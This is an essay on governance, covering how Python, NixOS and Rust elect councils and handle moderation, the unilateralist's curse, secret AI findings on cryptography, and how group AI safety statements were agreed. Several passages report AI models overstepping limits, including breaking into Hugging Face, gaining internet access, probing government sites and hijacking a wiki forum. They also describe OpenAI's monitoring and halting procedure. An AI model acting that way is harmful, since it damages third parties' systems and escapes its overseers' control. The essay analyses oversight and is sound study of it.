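Guido van Rossum created Python and had the final say over it until July 2018. Developers suggested changes in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), which he accepted or rejected. PEP 572 proposed a symbol, `:=`, that saves a value in the middle of a longer expression. Critics thought it made code harder to read. Van Rossum accepted the proposal after months of angry argument and then resigned, complaining that he had fought very hard for it and that many people despised his decision. He left the core developers, the volunteers who maintain Python, to decide how to govern it.

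After Guido van Rossum stepped down as Python's leader in 2018, its core developers wrote seven rival plans for governing the project. One kept a single leader. *The External Council Governance Model* (Dower, 2018) gave the final decisions to outsiders. *PEP 8015* proposed a committee that would decide only how decisions get made, and would leave the decisions themselves to delegates or to a two-thirds vote of core developers. The winning plan gave an elected council of five nearly all of van Rossum's power. *An update on Python's governance* describes that power as absolute, except that the council can't influence its own election, but adds that the council should use it as little as possible. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council.

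The current rules are in Python's *PEP 13* (2018):

- Core developers elect all five members after each major release, which now comes once a year. There are no term limits.
- At most two members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates do, the one with the least support drops out and the sixth-placed candidate moves up.
- Any core developer can call for a vote of no confidence in one member or the whole council. If another seconds it within a week, the core developers vote, and two-thirds of those voting can remove the member or the council.
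- The council needs a majority for most decisions, but at least two-thirds to expel a core developer, which means 4 to 1 when all five members vote.
- Only a two-thirds vote of the core developers can change these rules.

The employer limit addresses the worry that people would trust Python less if one company even seemed to dominate it. The limit doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest, as a developer explained in *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee*.

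### Six candidates for five seats

No council has since resigned over a proposal, as van Rossum did over PEP 572. Python 3.15 came out in October 2026, and Core Dispatch (2026), a newsletter about Python's development, reported the results of the first election for a separate council on software packaging. Python's community evidently likes the model enough to extend it to packaging.

It is less clear that voters hold the council accountable. Seventeen people stood in the first election and between eight and ten in each of the next six, according to van Kemenade's *Steering Council election* (2026). In 2025, six candidates ran for five seats, so voters could reject only one of them. Only two of the nine candidates in the election that ends on 16 December 2026 have served before, so at least three of the five current members are leaving without having been voted out. A short list of candidates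 may mean that the core developers are content, or that few of them want the job.

The council's hardest recent disputes have been about conduct. In August 2024 it suspended Tim Peters, one of Python's longest-serving developers, for three months. In 2025 people argued on Python's forum about an 18-month suspension of Franz Király, who had stood for the board of the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. Critics in the thread, *Suspension of Franz Király*, objected that the foundation's unelected conduct group, which wrote the code of conduct, also acts as investigator, prosecutor and judge. One recalled that most council members had agreed, at least in theory, to stop deciding bans themselves, but that the effort had failed.

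A defender of the foundation replied that its members elect the board and had voted on a disputed bylaw change. He thought a few people attacked the process whenever they disliked the result. The critics said they had accepted that vote and were complaining about moderation, which they didn't know whom to ask to change. Several participants, including some who sympathised with the moderators, wanted a clearer way to propose changes to it.

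The critics are right that the council's elections don't give voters control of the conduct group. Core developers can vote out a councillor over a suspension, but most forum users can't. To change the conduct group, they would have to join the foundation, elect a different board and hope that the new board stepped in.

### NixOS elects a committee

Nix is a tool for installing software, NixOS is a version of Linux built around it, and Nixpkgs is the collection of software packages they both use. *Dazed and confused* (joepie91, 2025), written by a longtime participant, blamed the Nix project's troubles on leaders who ignored complaints for years. At first the complaints were about poor documentation and slow reviews. As the project grew, people also began fighting about moderation and the involvement of arms companies, and nobody had a reliable way to settle these disputes.

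In 2024 an assembly wrote a constitution for the Nix project, asked the community for comments and finalised it that September. The Nix Election Committee's *Results for the Nix Steering Committee Election 2024* (2024) reported 450 ballots and a turnout of 56 per cent, which implies about 800 eligible voters. Under NixOS's *Nix Governance Constitution*, people qualify to vote automatically if they have contributed at least 25 accepted changes in the past four years or have used their right to merge other people's work. Others can ask the election organisers to recognise an equivalent contribution, such as running events. This is a good way to define an electorate, because the organisers can settle most cases from the project's own records.

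Voters elect a seven-member steering committee for staggered two-year terms. Most decisions need four votes, and changing the constitution needs five. Voters can't remove a member early, but the committee can call a new election for all its seats.

### Five moderators resign

On 27 September 2025, five of the seven NixOS moderators resigned. *A statement from members of the moderation team* accuses committee members of stalling or subverting the moderators' decisions and pressing them to act against particular people. It also accuses the committee of trying to remove moderators without giving a reason and to install a candidate the moderators had already rejected as unsuitable, and it calls on the whole committee to resign.

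Robert Hensing, a committee member, replied that moderators had been acting on opinions and personal considerations instead of the code of conduct. He said they had refused to answer to the committee, the only body that oversaw them, and asked whether they wanted an elected body to be accountable to unelected people. The individual cases are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell who was right about them. Another committee member, Gabriella Gonzalez, later accepted part of the blame, having voted for the changes that prompted the resignations. Gonzalez's admission supports the moderators' claim that the committee intervened, but doesn't show whether it had good reason to.

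Hensing's argument about elections is serious. A banned contributor loses the right to vote, so moderators who answered to nobody could affect who elects the committee. If they also chose their fellow moderators, no outsider could correct a shared bias.

Elected committee members are contributors too, so moderators may have to discipline them. Members who can appoint or dismiss moderators help choose who judges their conduct. They could also press moderators to ban critics who would otherwise vote against them. Winning an election gives members a good claim to help write the rules, but a much weaker claim to decide how those rules apply to their friends and opponents.

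### The voters' answer

One committee member had already left that month, and Gonzalez and another member were ending their terms a year early. Gonzalez proposed a new election for all seven seats. Three of the six remaining members voted for it, but it needed four votes because the constitution required a majority of all seven seats and the empty seat counted as an abstention.

She then proposed letting voters decide in November whether to fill all seven seats or only the five already due for election. Her *Ballot measure to restore trust in the Steering Committee* needed five votes and again got three. One of the two members whose terms were at stake argued that representatives should be able to do something unpopular and let people judge it at the next election. Opponents added that voters who wanted everyone gone could elect people who would call a new election. A critic replied that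 this would take four of the five new members, and so 80 per cent of the voters. Under the proportional method NixOS used, just over two-thirds would have been enough, though that is still a large majority.

In the November election, K900, one of the moderators who had resigned, was the first choice of 99 voters, and the next candidate was the first choice of 40, according to a count posted under *Results for the second Nix Steering Committee election 2025* (2025). But Tom Berek, who had voted for the same moderation changes as Gonzalez, won another term. In a proportional count for five seats, just over a sixth of the vote guarantees a seat, so a minority can keep a member whom most voters want to remove.

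The election changed how the committee behaved. It began publishing a log of its votes, and within two weeks it had amended the constitution to count empty seats in favour of a new election, as Gabriella439 reported in *Constitutional amendment approved*. Under that rule, the vote for a new election that failed by one would have passed.

### The failed attempt to rebuild moderation

The new committee still had to replace the moderators. In December 2025 it approved a plan for former moderators to run moderation temporarily and recruit a permanent team by April 2026. It promised a "firewall" to keep committee members out of daily moderation. But the temporary team was not ready until April, and the committee extended the deadline to August.

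Christina Sørensen, the only member to vote against the plan, led much of the work on it and then gave up in June. In *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process* (Sørensen, 2026), she objected to a draft policy on appeals. Most banned people would need two contributors with merging rights to vouch that the ban was a mistake, which would be hard for a newcomer who knew nobody. Banned people might not learn everything the committee was weighing against them, and their appeals would fail automatically if the committee did nothing for three months. Sørensen argued that a banned person should not suffer for the committee's slowness.

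Julien Malka, another member elected in 2025, had spent months getting six of the seven members to accept the plan. In his *Steering Committee Report* (2026), he complained that almost none of them then helped carry it out, an attitude he described as "it's not my proposal, it's not my problem". By August he had no energy left for it either, and the work had stalled.

That month a second team quit. The committee had created the Nixpkgs core team in September 2025 to lead the work on software packages. By January, two of its four members had left, including K900, who had joined the committee. The remaining two asked for recruits and got only one active applicant. In its farewell post, the team accused the committee of micromanaging its teams while responding slowly to their concerns. John Ericson, a committee member, called the micromanagement charge "objectively false" because the core team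 had hardly ever been on the committee's agenda, as Linuxiac reported in *Nixpkgs Core Team Dissolves, Leaving Governance Duties Without a Direct Owner*. Both accounts could be partly true, because a committee that seldom discusses a team can neglect it and still take over its subjects without asking, which the team also complained about.

Malka thinks the voting method is partly to blame, because proportional elections put someone from every faction on the committee, so its members begin by distrusting each other and need days or weeks to find four votes. In Python's elections, voters give each candidate up to five stars. The two candidates with the most stars go into a runoff, and the one more voters prefer wins the first seat. The process is repeated for each remaining seat. If 60 per cent of the voters always favoured one group's candidates and 40 per cent another's, the larger group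 could win all five seats, rather than the three it would win in a proportional system.

A council drawn from one group can decide faster, but the minority may have nobody on it. Python also has far fewer voters, which may matter more than how it counts their votes. Three of the seven members of NixOS's 2025 committee had also served on its first. Malka blames some of the distrust of other teams on members from that first term, so he doesn't attribute all the trouble to the constitution.

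### How Rust separates the two bodies

All the moderators of the Rust programming language project resigned in November 2021 to protest against a core team that they said answered to nobody. According to the Rust Project's *Follow-up on the moderation issue* (2021), the two teams had disagreed for eight months over how to handle complaints about Rust team members, and had no clear procedure to follow. A Leadership Council replaced the core team in June 2023.

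Each of Rust's main teams, such as the compiler team, sends one representative to the Leadership Council for a year and chooses that person however it likes, so Rust's members don't elect the council directly. The moderation team is one of these teams. According to the Rust Project's *Leadership Council*, the council can't abolish the moderation team or change its responsibilities without that team's agreement.

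The council can't overrule a moderation decision either. A council member who thinks the moderators broke their own procedures can start an audit. The auditors are "contingent moderators", whom the council and the moderation team approve in advance and who belong to neither. They check whether the moderators followed the rules but don't decide the case again. If the moderators plan to exclude a project member from a shared space for more than a week, anyone involved who asks for an audit automatically gets one.

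If all this fails, either body can end both. The wording in the Rust Project's *Moderation, disagreements, and conflicts* is that the council "may simultaneously dissolve itself and the moderation team", and the moderators have the matching power. Several conditions apply:

- The body that acts must believe the other has a systemic problem, and the two must have failed to agree on a remedy.
- The decision must be unanimous. The moderators can make it only if there are at least three of them, and their representative on the council takes no part.
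- The teams then choose new representatives, and the contingent moderators take over.
- Nobody who loses a post may serve on either body for at least a year.

So neither side can dismiss the other and stay in power. This discourages people from using the rule to win an ordinary argument, though it does little to deter anyone who was already about to leave. The Rust Project describes using the rule as an absolute last resort and expects bad results.

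During the NixOS crisis, some people wished the project's constitution had the same rule, but it might not have helped. Two of the seven NixOS moderators didn't join the resignation, so the other five could not have dissolved the committee without persuading both of them. Rust's audits would probably have been more useful, because they could have established, before the two sides stopped trusting each other, whether the moderators were ignoring the code of conduct.

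### What 637 constitutions contain

Python, NixOS and Rust are well known partly because of their crises. In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied a much broader group of 637 GitHub projects that keep their governance rules in a public file. They compared the first version of each file with the latest as of May 2022.

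Their software broke each rule into parts. In "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap", for example, the committee is the role, ratifying is the action, and "must" makes it an obligation. The researchers sorted the roles into 20 kinds and the actions into seven, and counted how many kinds each project used. The main comparisons use only the 279 projects that had versions from different days.

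The average number of kinds of role in a file rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of kinds of action rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Later files were longer, and adjusting for length removed more than half of each increase. Projects also spread their rules a little more evenly among roles. Noori and colleagues measured this with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of rules about each role. A file whose rules are split equally between two roles scores 1, and one whose rules are split equally among four scores 2. The average rose from 1.78 to 1.87, which is roughly equivalent to going from 3.4 to 3.6 equally common roles.

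The share of rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.6 to 2.7 per cent, but the comparison covered 20 kinds of role, so one such change could easily be due to chance. The share about project leaders barely changed. Projects seem to add committees and duties around a leader more often than they remove the leader's role.

The study can't show that projects with fuller constitutions do better. Noori and colleagues didn't measure software quality, how long contributors stayed or whether contributors trusted their leaders, and they didn't include projects without written constitutions for comparison. They also studied what projects wrote, which may differ from what people did. NixOS would have scored well for its detailed list of roles and powers while its moderators were resigning.

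### What seems to have helped

The three projects differ most in who can remove leaders and who controls bans.

| Project | Who chooses the council | Who can remove members early | Who controls bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Core developers, every year | Two-thirds of core developers who vote | The council and the foundation's conduct group |
| NixOS | Contributors, for two-year terms | Only the committee itself | Moderators, under the committee |
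| Rust | Each main team sends one person for a year | The team can replace its representative, and the council or the moderators can dissolve both bodies | Moderators, subject to audits |

In all three projects, it was clear who was entitled to vote, so they avoided the argument that stopped Moskovitz from handing over his grants. Merged code is a public record of who has done the work. AI safety researchers could use published papers in the same way, but this would leave out many people at companies that keep their research private. Even a good list of voters needs protection from the council it elects. Python's core developers admit new voters by a two-thirds vote, but the council can veto their choices, which gives it some influence over its own electorate.

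Short terms probably helped Python, because voters who disliked the council could replace all of it within about a year. Staggered terms preserve experience but make voters wait longer. Kubernetes, a large project for running software across many computers, has staggered terms. Its *Announcing the 2026 Steering Committee Election Results* (2026) reports that three of the committee's seven seats were up for election that year, so voters could not have replaced a majority at once. A recall vote like Python's matters more when terms are staggered.

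The strongest lesson from NixOS is that someone outside a conflict between governing bodies should have the job of investigating it. The NixOS constitution allowed the committee to take back any power it had delegated, so when the committee and the moderators fell out, the moderators could only obey or resign. Nobody outside the dispute was responsible for finding out what had happened. Rust gives that job to its contingent moderators, and a forum could appoint similar people without holding an election. On LessWrong, such people could have asked Scott Alexander, before Habryka announced the ban, whether Achmiz had discouraged him from posting.

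## Decisions that are secret, urgent or irreversible

A forum can lift a mistaken ban and voters can replace a bad council, but some decisions in AI safety research can't be reversed. Some are also too urgent to wait for a discussion, or depend on facts too dangerous to share. Open consensus looks weakest for these decisions, because it works only if people have time to argue and know the relevant facts.

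### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it is too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which each member of a group can act alone, so the one who most overestimates the value of acting decides for everyone.

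This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless. Suppose 20 researchers know about a result that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that someone publishes. For *N* people who each go wrong with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

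Bostrom and colleagues calculate *p* from how bad the idea is. Each person's estimate is the idea's true value plus a random error, and the person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. With five people, at least one does so 58 per cent of the time. Mistaken action is most likely when an idea is only mildly bad, because more people misjudge it.

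Requiring everyone's approval has the opposite fault of blocking good releases. If each of the 20 people has a 95 per cent chance of recognising a good release, all of them will approve it only 36 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each kind of mistake happens under different rules, for 20 people who are each right 95 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad release goes out | Chance that a good release goes out |
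| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 8% | Almost 100% |
| 11 (a majority) | About one in two billion | Almost 100% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 36% |

Requiring a second and third signature removes most of the danger and blocks almost no good releases. But the table's figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently, and researchers who read the same papers and trust the same tests often don't. If the 20 work in four teams of five and teammates always agree, there are only four separate judgements, so the chance that somebody publishes a bad result falls to 19 per cent. If all 20 always agree, it is 5 per cent.

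Shared mistakes weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make majority voting, the best remedy for it, much less effective. If 20 people each err one time in 20, a majority vote goes wrong about one time in two billion when their errors are independent, but one time in 20 when they all have the same blind spot.

### Holding back without changing one's mind

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, and this may settle the matter. But they often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and they may not know who else has made the same discovery.

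Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. A researcher can similarly ask what a release would be worth if everyone else who could make it had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the true values of ideas vary as much as people's errors do. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, at least one standard deviation. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, because they would have to estimate the release's value numerically and guess how many others could make it.

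The third remedy is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the 20 researchers agreed that only the tallest could publish, the chance of a bad release would drop from 64 to 5 per cent. A single head could therefore reduce the risk without being wiser than anyone else, provided everyone else held back. A majority vote is much safer than a single head when people's errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws or customs where these prevent people from acting alone, and otherwise holding a majority vote among those who could act. People who can't communicate could imagine how such a vote would go.

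Such a vote is biased, though, because people who thought an idea was bad may never have gained the ability to carry it out. For example, a vote among the companies that can build the most advanced AI models would leave out researchers who refused to help build them. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, and excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

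### Everyone consulted has to know the secret

Rough consensus depends on objectors explaining what is wrong with a proposal. If the proposal is to publish a dangerous method, they can't do this properly without learning the method. Each person consulted becomes another person who could release it, so a wider group may be the worse choice even if it judges better. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of releasing it, telling ten people creates a risk of about 10 per cent, and telling 100 creates a risk of about 63 per cent.

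The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are an example of this. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the systems. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the warning was about their findings. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

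The companies and US officials decided what to disclose, but the companies have not said who had the final word. They named no outside cryptographer who had checked the findings. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and two other companies joined them in backing the government's call for a faster move to new encryption, but this doesn't show that any of the six had seen the details.

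Other people had to work out what the warning meant. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued its own notice the same day describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies also left open whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

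That advice shows how much people can do without knowing the secret. An organisation can replace its old encryption without learning how to break it, though it can't tell which of its systems to fix first. The case for withholding the methods is also strong, because they can be published later but can't be made secret again. Attackers could use them at once, while defenders may need years to replace all their old encryption.

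But silence works only while nobody else makes the same discovery. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

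### Letting a few outsiders look

Anthropic was more open with another set of results, unrelated to the withheld findings. These concern lattice cryptography, the leading kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the company shared the results with the government and outside cryptographers before publishing them. The cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members from universities, research institutes and industry. Several members saw the results on 16 November, and the group published its assessment two weeks later.

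The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says the new attack would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks on the current US standards, which include ML-KEM. The group expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether their improvements will make the standards easier to break in practice. It encourages hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, so the IETF participants who opposed using ML-KEM alone now have some evidence for their view.

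Once the lattice results were public, cybersecurity experts could debate how much they mattered, and many thought Anthropic had caused needless alarm. Outsiders cannot assess the importance of the withheld findings in this way.

A review group like this is a compromise in which a few experts read the secret material and tell everyone else how serious it is. But *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) found nothing on the group's website about how it chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. Its members serve in a personal capacity. The researcher who announced it works at Anthropic, although he said the group was independent of the company. The group has asked AI laboratories to disclose which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they put into each.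 This would help outsiders judge how thorough the search was, but a list of the systems that resisted would also hint at the ones that did not.

### About an hour to stop a model

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed how it watches models during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.
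2. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI has since built a central system for carrying out such orders. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the automated monitors can also pause a job themselves. If the control system fails or somebody tampers with it, the models can't continue until it is working again.

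Even with people making the decision, the whole sequence should take little more than an hour, whereas Apache generally keeps a vote open for 72 hours. The three teams also don't have to agree that the model is dangerous. If they still disagree when the time is up, they haven't ruled out the danger, and the work should stop.

OpenAI can let many people and programs stop a job because it can restart the job afterwards. Suppose any of 20 independent monitors can stop a job, and each raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless jobs. Together they would stop 64 per cent of harmless jobs, the same figure as for the 20 researchers. That would waste a lot of computing time, but no mistaken stop would be permanent.

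Restarting deserves more scrutiny than pausing, and there is usually more time for it. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months. Eleven days would have been long enough for outsiders to examine the evidence and comment before work resumed.

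After the Hugging Face incident, the security company CrowdStrike helped to review the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But OpenAI chose these reviewers, and they examined one incident. In its August procedure, OpenAI named no outside reviewers for individual alerts, though it said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

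A proper review would cover a random sample of dismissed alarms as well as the halts, because wrongly dismissing an alarm is a worse mistake than halting unnecessarily. The research team has a reason to judge an alarm false, since its own work would otherwise stop. The reviewer would also need to see what the teams knew when the 30 minutes ran out.

### Rules written in the open

A community can settle in advance how a few people should handle secret or urgent cases. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. They needed consensus only on the guidelines, not on every later experiment. The suspension gave them time to argue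 while no one went ahead with the research.

AI safety researchers could similarly agree in advance on a rule for dangerous findings. For example, anyone who discovers a serious weakness in a widely used system could be required to take it to a panel of five experts from different organisations. Publication would need three votes. The panel would announce each decision to withhold a finding, without the details, and reconsider it every three months. People could debate every part of this rule without learning anything dangerous. They would also choose it before knowing whose discovery it would affect, which makes it harder to favour themselves.

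A panel of five could be surprisingly accurate. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a result safe, and they err independently, a majority will make that mistake in only about one in 860 cases. Adding dozens more people would improve the judgement very little, and each would have to know the secret. The choice of members would matter more, because five people from one company would probably make many of the same mistakes.

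Advance rules are weak if the people they bind can change them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its own safety framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There were good reasons to revise that document, since most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But if a company can write, apply and rewrite a rule, outsiders have little assurance that the rule will survive commercial pressure. The rule would be more dependable if any change needed the consent of people outside the company.

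### Asking grantees how they decide

Funders could give researchers a reason to write such rules. One proposal would require applicants for AI safety grants to document how their group makes decisions, especially about research that could help attackers as well as defenders. The funders would then build a shared library of procedures that others could copy. Other risky fields already keep such records. Clinical trials have decision logs and safety monitoring, and space agencies record objections to a mission and how they resolved them.

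Under this requirement, the twelve researchers with the dataset would have had to say who could approve its release before they built it, when nobody yet knew which prompts would still work on public models. The requirement would also suit secret research, because a group can describe its procedure without revealing what it is working on.

Supporters of the requirement point out that AI models can now draft the paperwork in minutes. This makes the requirement easy to meet, but it also makes the documents easy to fake. A polished policy on dangerous results doesn't show that anyone follows it. A funder would learn more from a short record of one real decision, including who objected and what the group did about it. Regulators can also stop a clinical trial if its records are bad, but a funder can only stop paying. And the requirement would not apply to the largest AI companies, which don't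 depend on grants and make many of the most dangerous discoveries.

### Mistakes a small circle can hide

People trusted with a dangerous secret can also use that secrecy to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI reportedly did something like this in 2026. According to Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company kept its AI agents' hijacking of the forum from the public, and its model had done the same thing in the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring companies to disclose such incidents within a few days might have helped, because the forum's users could have noticed the hijacking and complained if OpenAI missed the deadline. But if the secret were a mathematical weakness that only the company knew about, nobody outside the company would notice a missed deadline.

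People who keep the written records of their own decisions can leave out an objection or change a date. A group could avoid this by giving a dated copy to an outside reviewer as soon as it decides. Anthropic and OpenAI said they reported their cryptographic findings "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so the public can't check this. A reviewer with dated records could confirm or correct the claim without revealing the findings.

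Sometimes the only check is an insider who speaks up. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to them presumably thought he should not leak them, so if he had imagined a vote among those officials, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, he would have kept quiet. They answer that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the rest, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may do some good where other pressures already stop people from acting alone.

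Employees of AI companies could lose their jobs by speaking out, and many own shares in the company, so they are probably too reluctant to report their employer's mistakes, even if researchers in general are too ready to publish dangerous methods. A rule can treat reporting a mistake differently from publishing a method, because saying that a model hijacked a forum doesn't teach anyone how to do it. The rule could forbid people to publish the method and still protect anyone who takes evidence of a cover-up to an outside reviewer. The reviewer might have to learn the method to check the evidence, but only one more person would then know it.

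## How many-author AI safety statements and standards were agreed

People from many organisations would have to accept any rule for handling dangerous findings. Since 2017, AI safety researchers have helped to write several texts that involved a hundred or more people. Large groups reach agreement partly by leaving out whatever they disagree about, but how much substance remains seems to depend less on the number of people than on what they would have to give up by agreeing to the text.

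### Ninety per cent of the people in the room

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a four-day conference on AI at Asilomar, where the microbiologists had met in 1975. More than 100 people attended, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and they produced a list of 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) how the list came about:

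1. The organisers read existing reports on AI, collected a wide range of views on how to manage it and boiled them down to a draft list.
2. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, and revised the list heavily in response.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They added some, improved others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees again, asking how far they supported each version.

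Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants. The institute reports this figure as a result and does not say whether it set the threshold beforehand. An organiser who sets a threshold after seeing the answers can choose which principles make the list.

In either case this was a large majority rather than consensus, because nobody had to answer the objections of the remaining tenth. The figure also applies to each principle separately. With 100 participants, ten could have opposed each of the 23 principles, and those 230 objections would be enough for every participant to have rejected at least two. If exactly 90 per cent had supported each principle and the objections were independent, only about 9 per cent of participants would have supported the whole list. The actual share was probably much higher, because the same few people tend to object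 to many things. Afterwards 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the list as a whole.

Some of the wording made it easy to agree. Under one principle, people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and everyone can decide for themselves how much is commensurate. Another is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The computer scientist Dan Weld, who signed the list, said that as a scientist he of course agreed with this, but he complained that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, a worry he considered a distraction. His signature counts as support, although he rejected what he took the principle to suggest. The principle on weapons is firmer, since it opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for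 preventing one.

The 90 per cent was also a share of only the people the institute had brought together, so a different guest list might have approved different principles. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) class the principles as industry-driven and use the history of biotechnology to examine their limits.

### Research agendas and expert reports

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore for a day to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from China and the United States, and officials from several governments' AI safety institutes. A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and all the participants could comment on it in writing and in person. The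 final version, published by June after several rounds of comments, was meant to contain the points on which they broadly agreed.

Song and colleagues mention no vote. The organisers drafted the text and judged what most people accepted, much as an IETF chair does, but they did not have to publish reasons or face appeals. The committee also narrowed the task in advance by excluding research on AI policy. It dealt with arguments over terminology by defining words for this document only, and made "no claims whatsoever" that its definitions were better than anybody else's. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

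A research agenda is fairly easy to agree on because a participant who thinks the draft neglects her subject can ask for another paragraph, and the others have little reason to refuse. But the long list that results gives readers little help in choosing between subjects. The 2026 edition opens with a summary for policymakers that covers seven areas, from cyber attacks to mental health, without ranking them. A funder who could afford to support only one would have to look elsewhere for advice on which to pick.

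*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is some evidence against the view that larger agreements say less. It had a steering committee of 14 and over 100 contributors from 13 countries, two more countries than the year before. They met on 18 and 19 May and finished in July. They were still blunter than their predecessors, warning that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable when they don't.

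They also explain why so many competitors could agree. Deciding together where research effort should go serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". For example, they call for research on practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A company can support that without knowing where the threshold will be or whether its next model will exceed it.

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses, handles disagreement differently. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the second, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,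 each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), these experts, led by the chair, had full discretion over the report. The panel gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2026).

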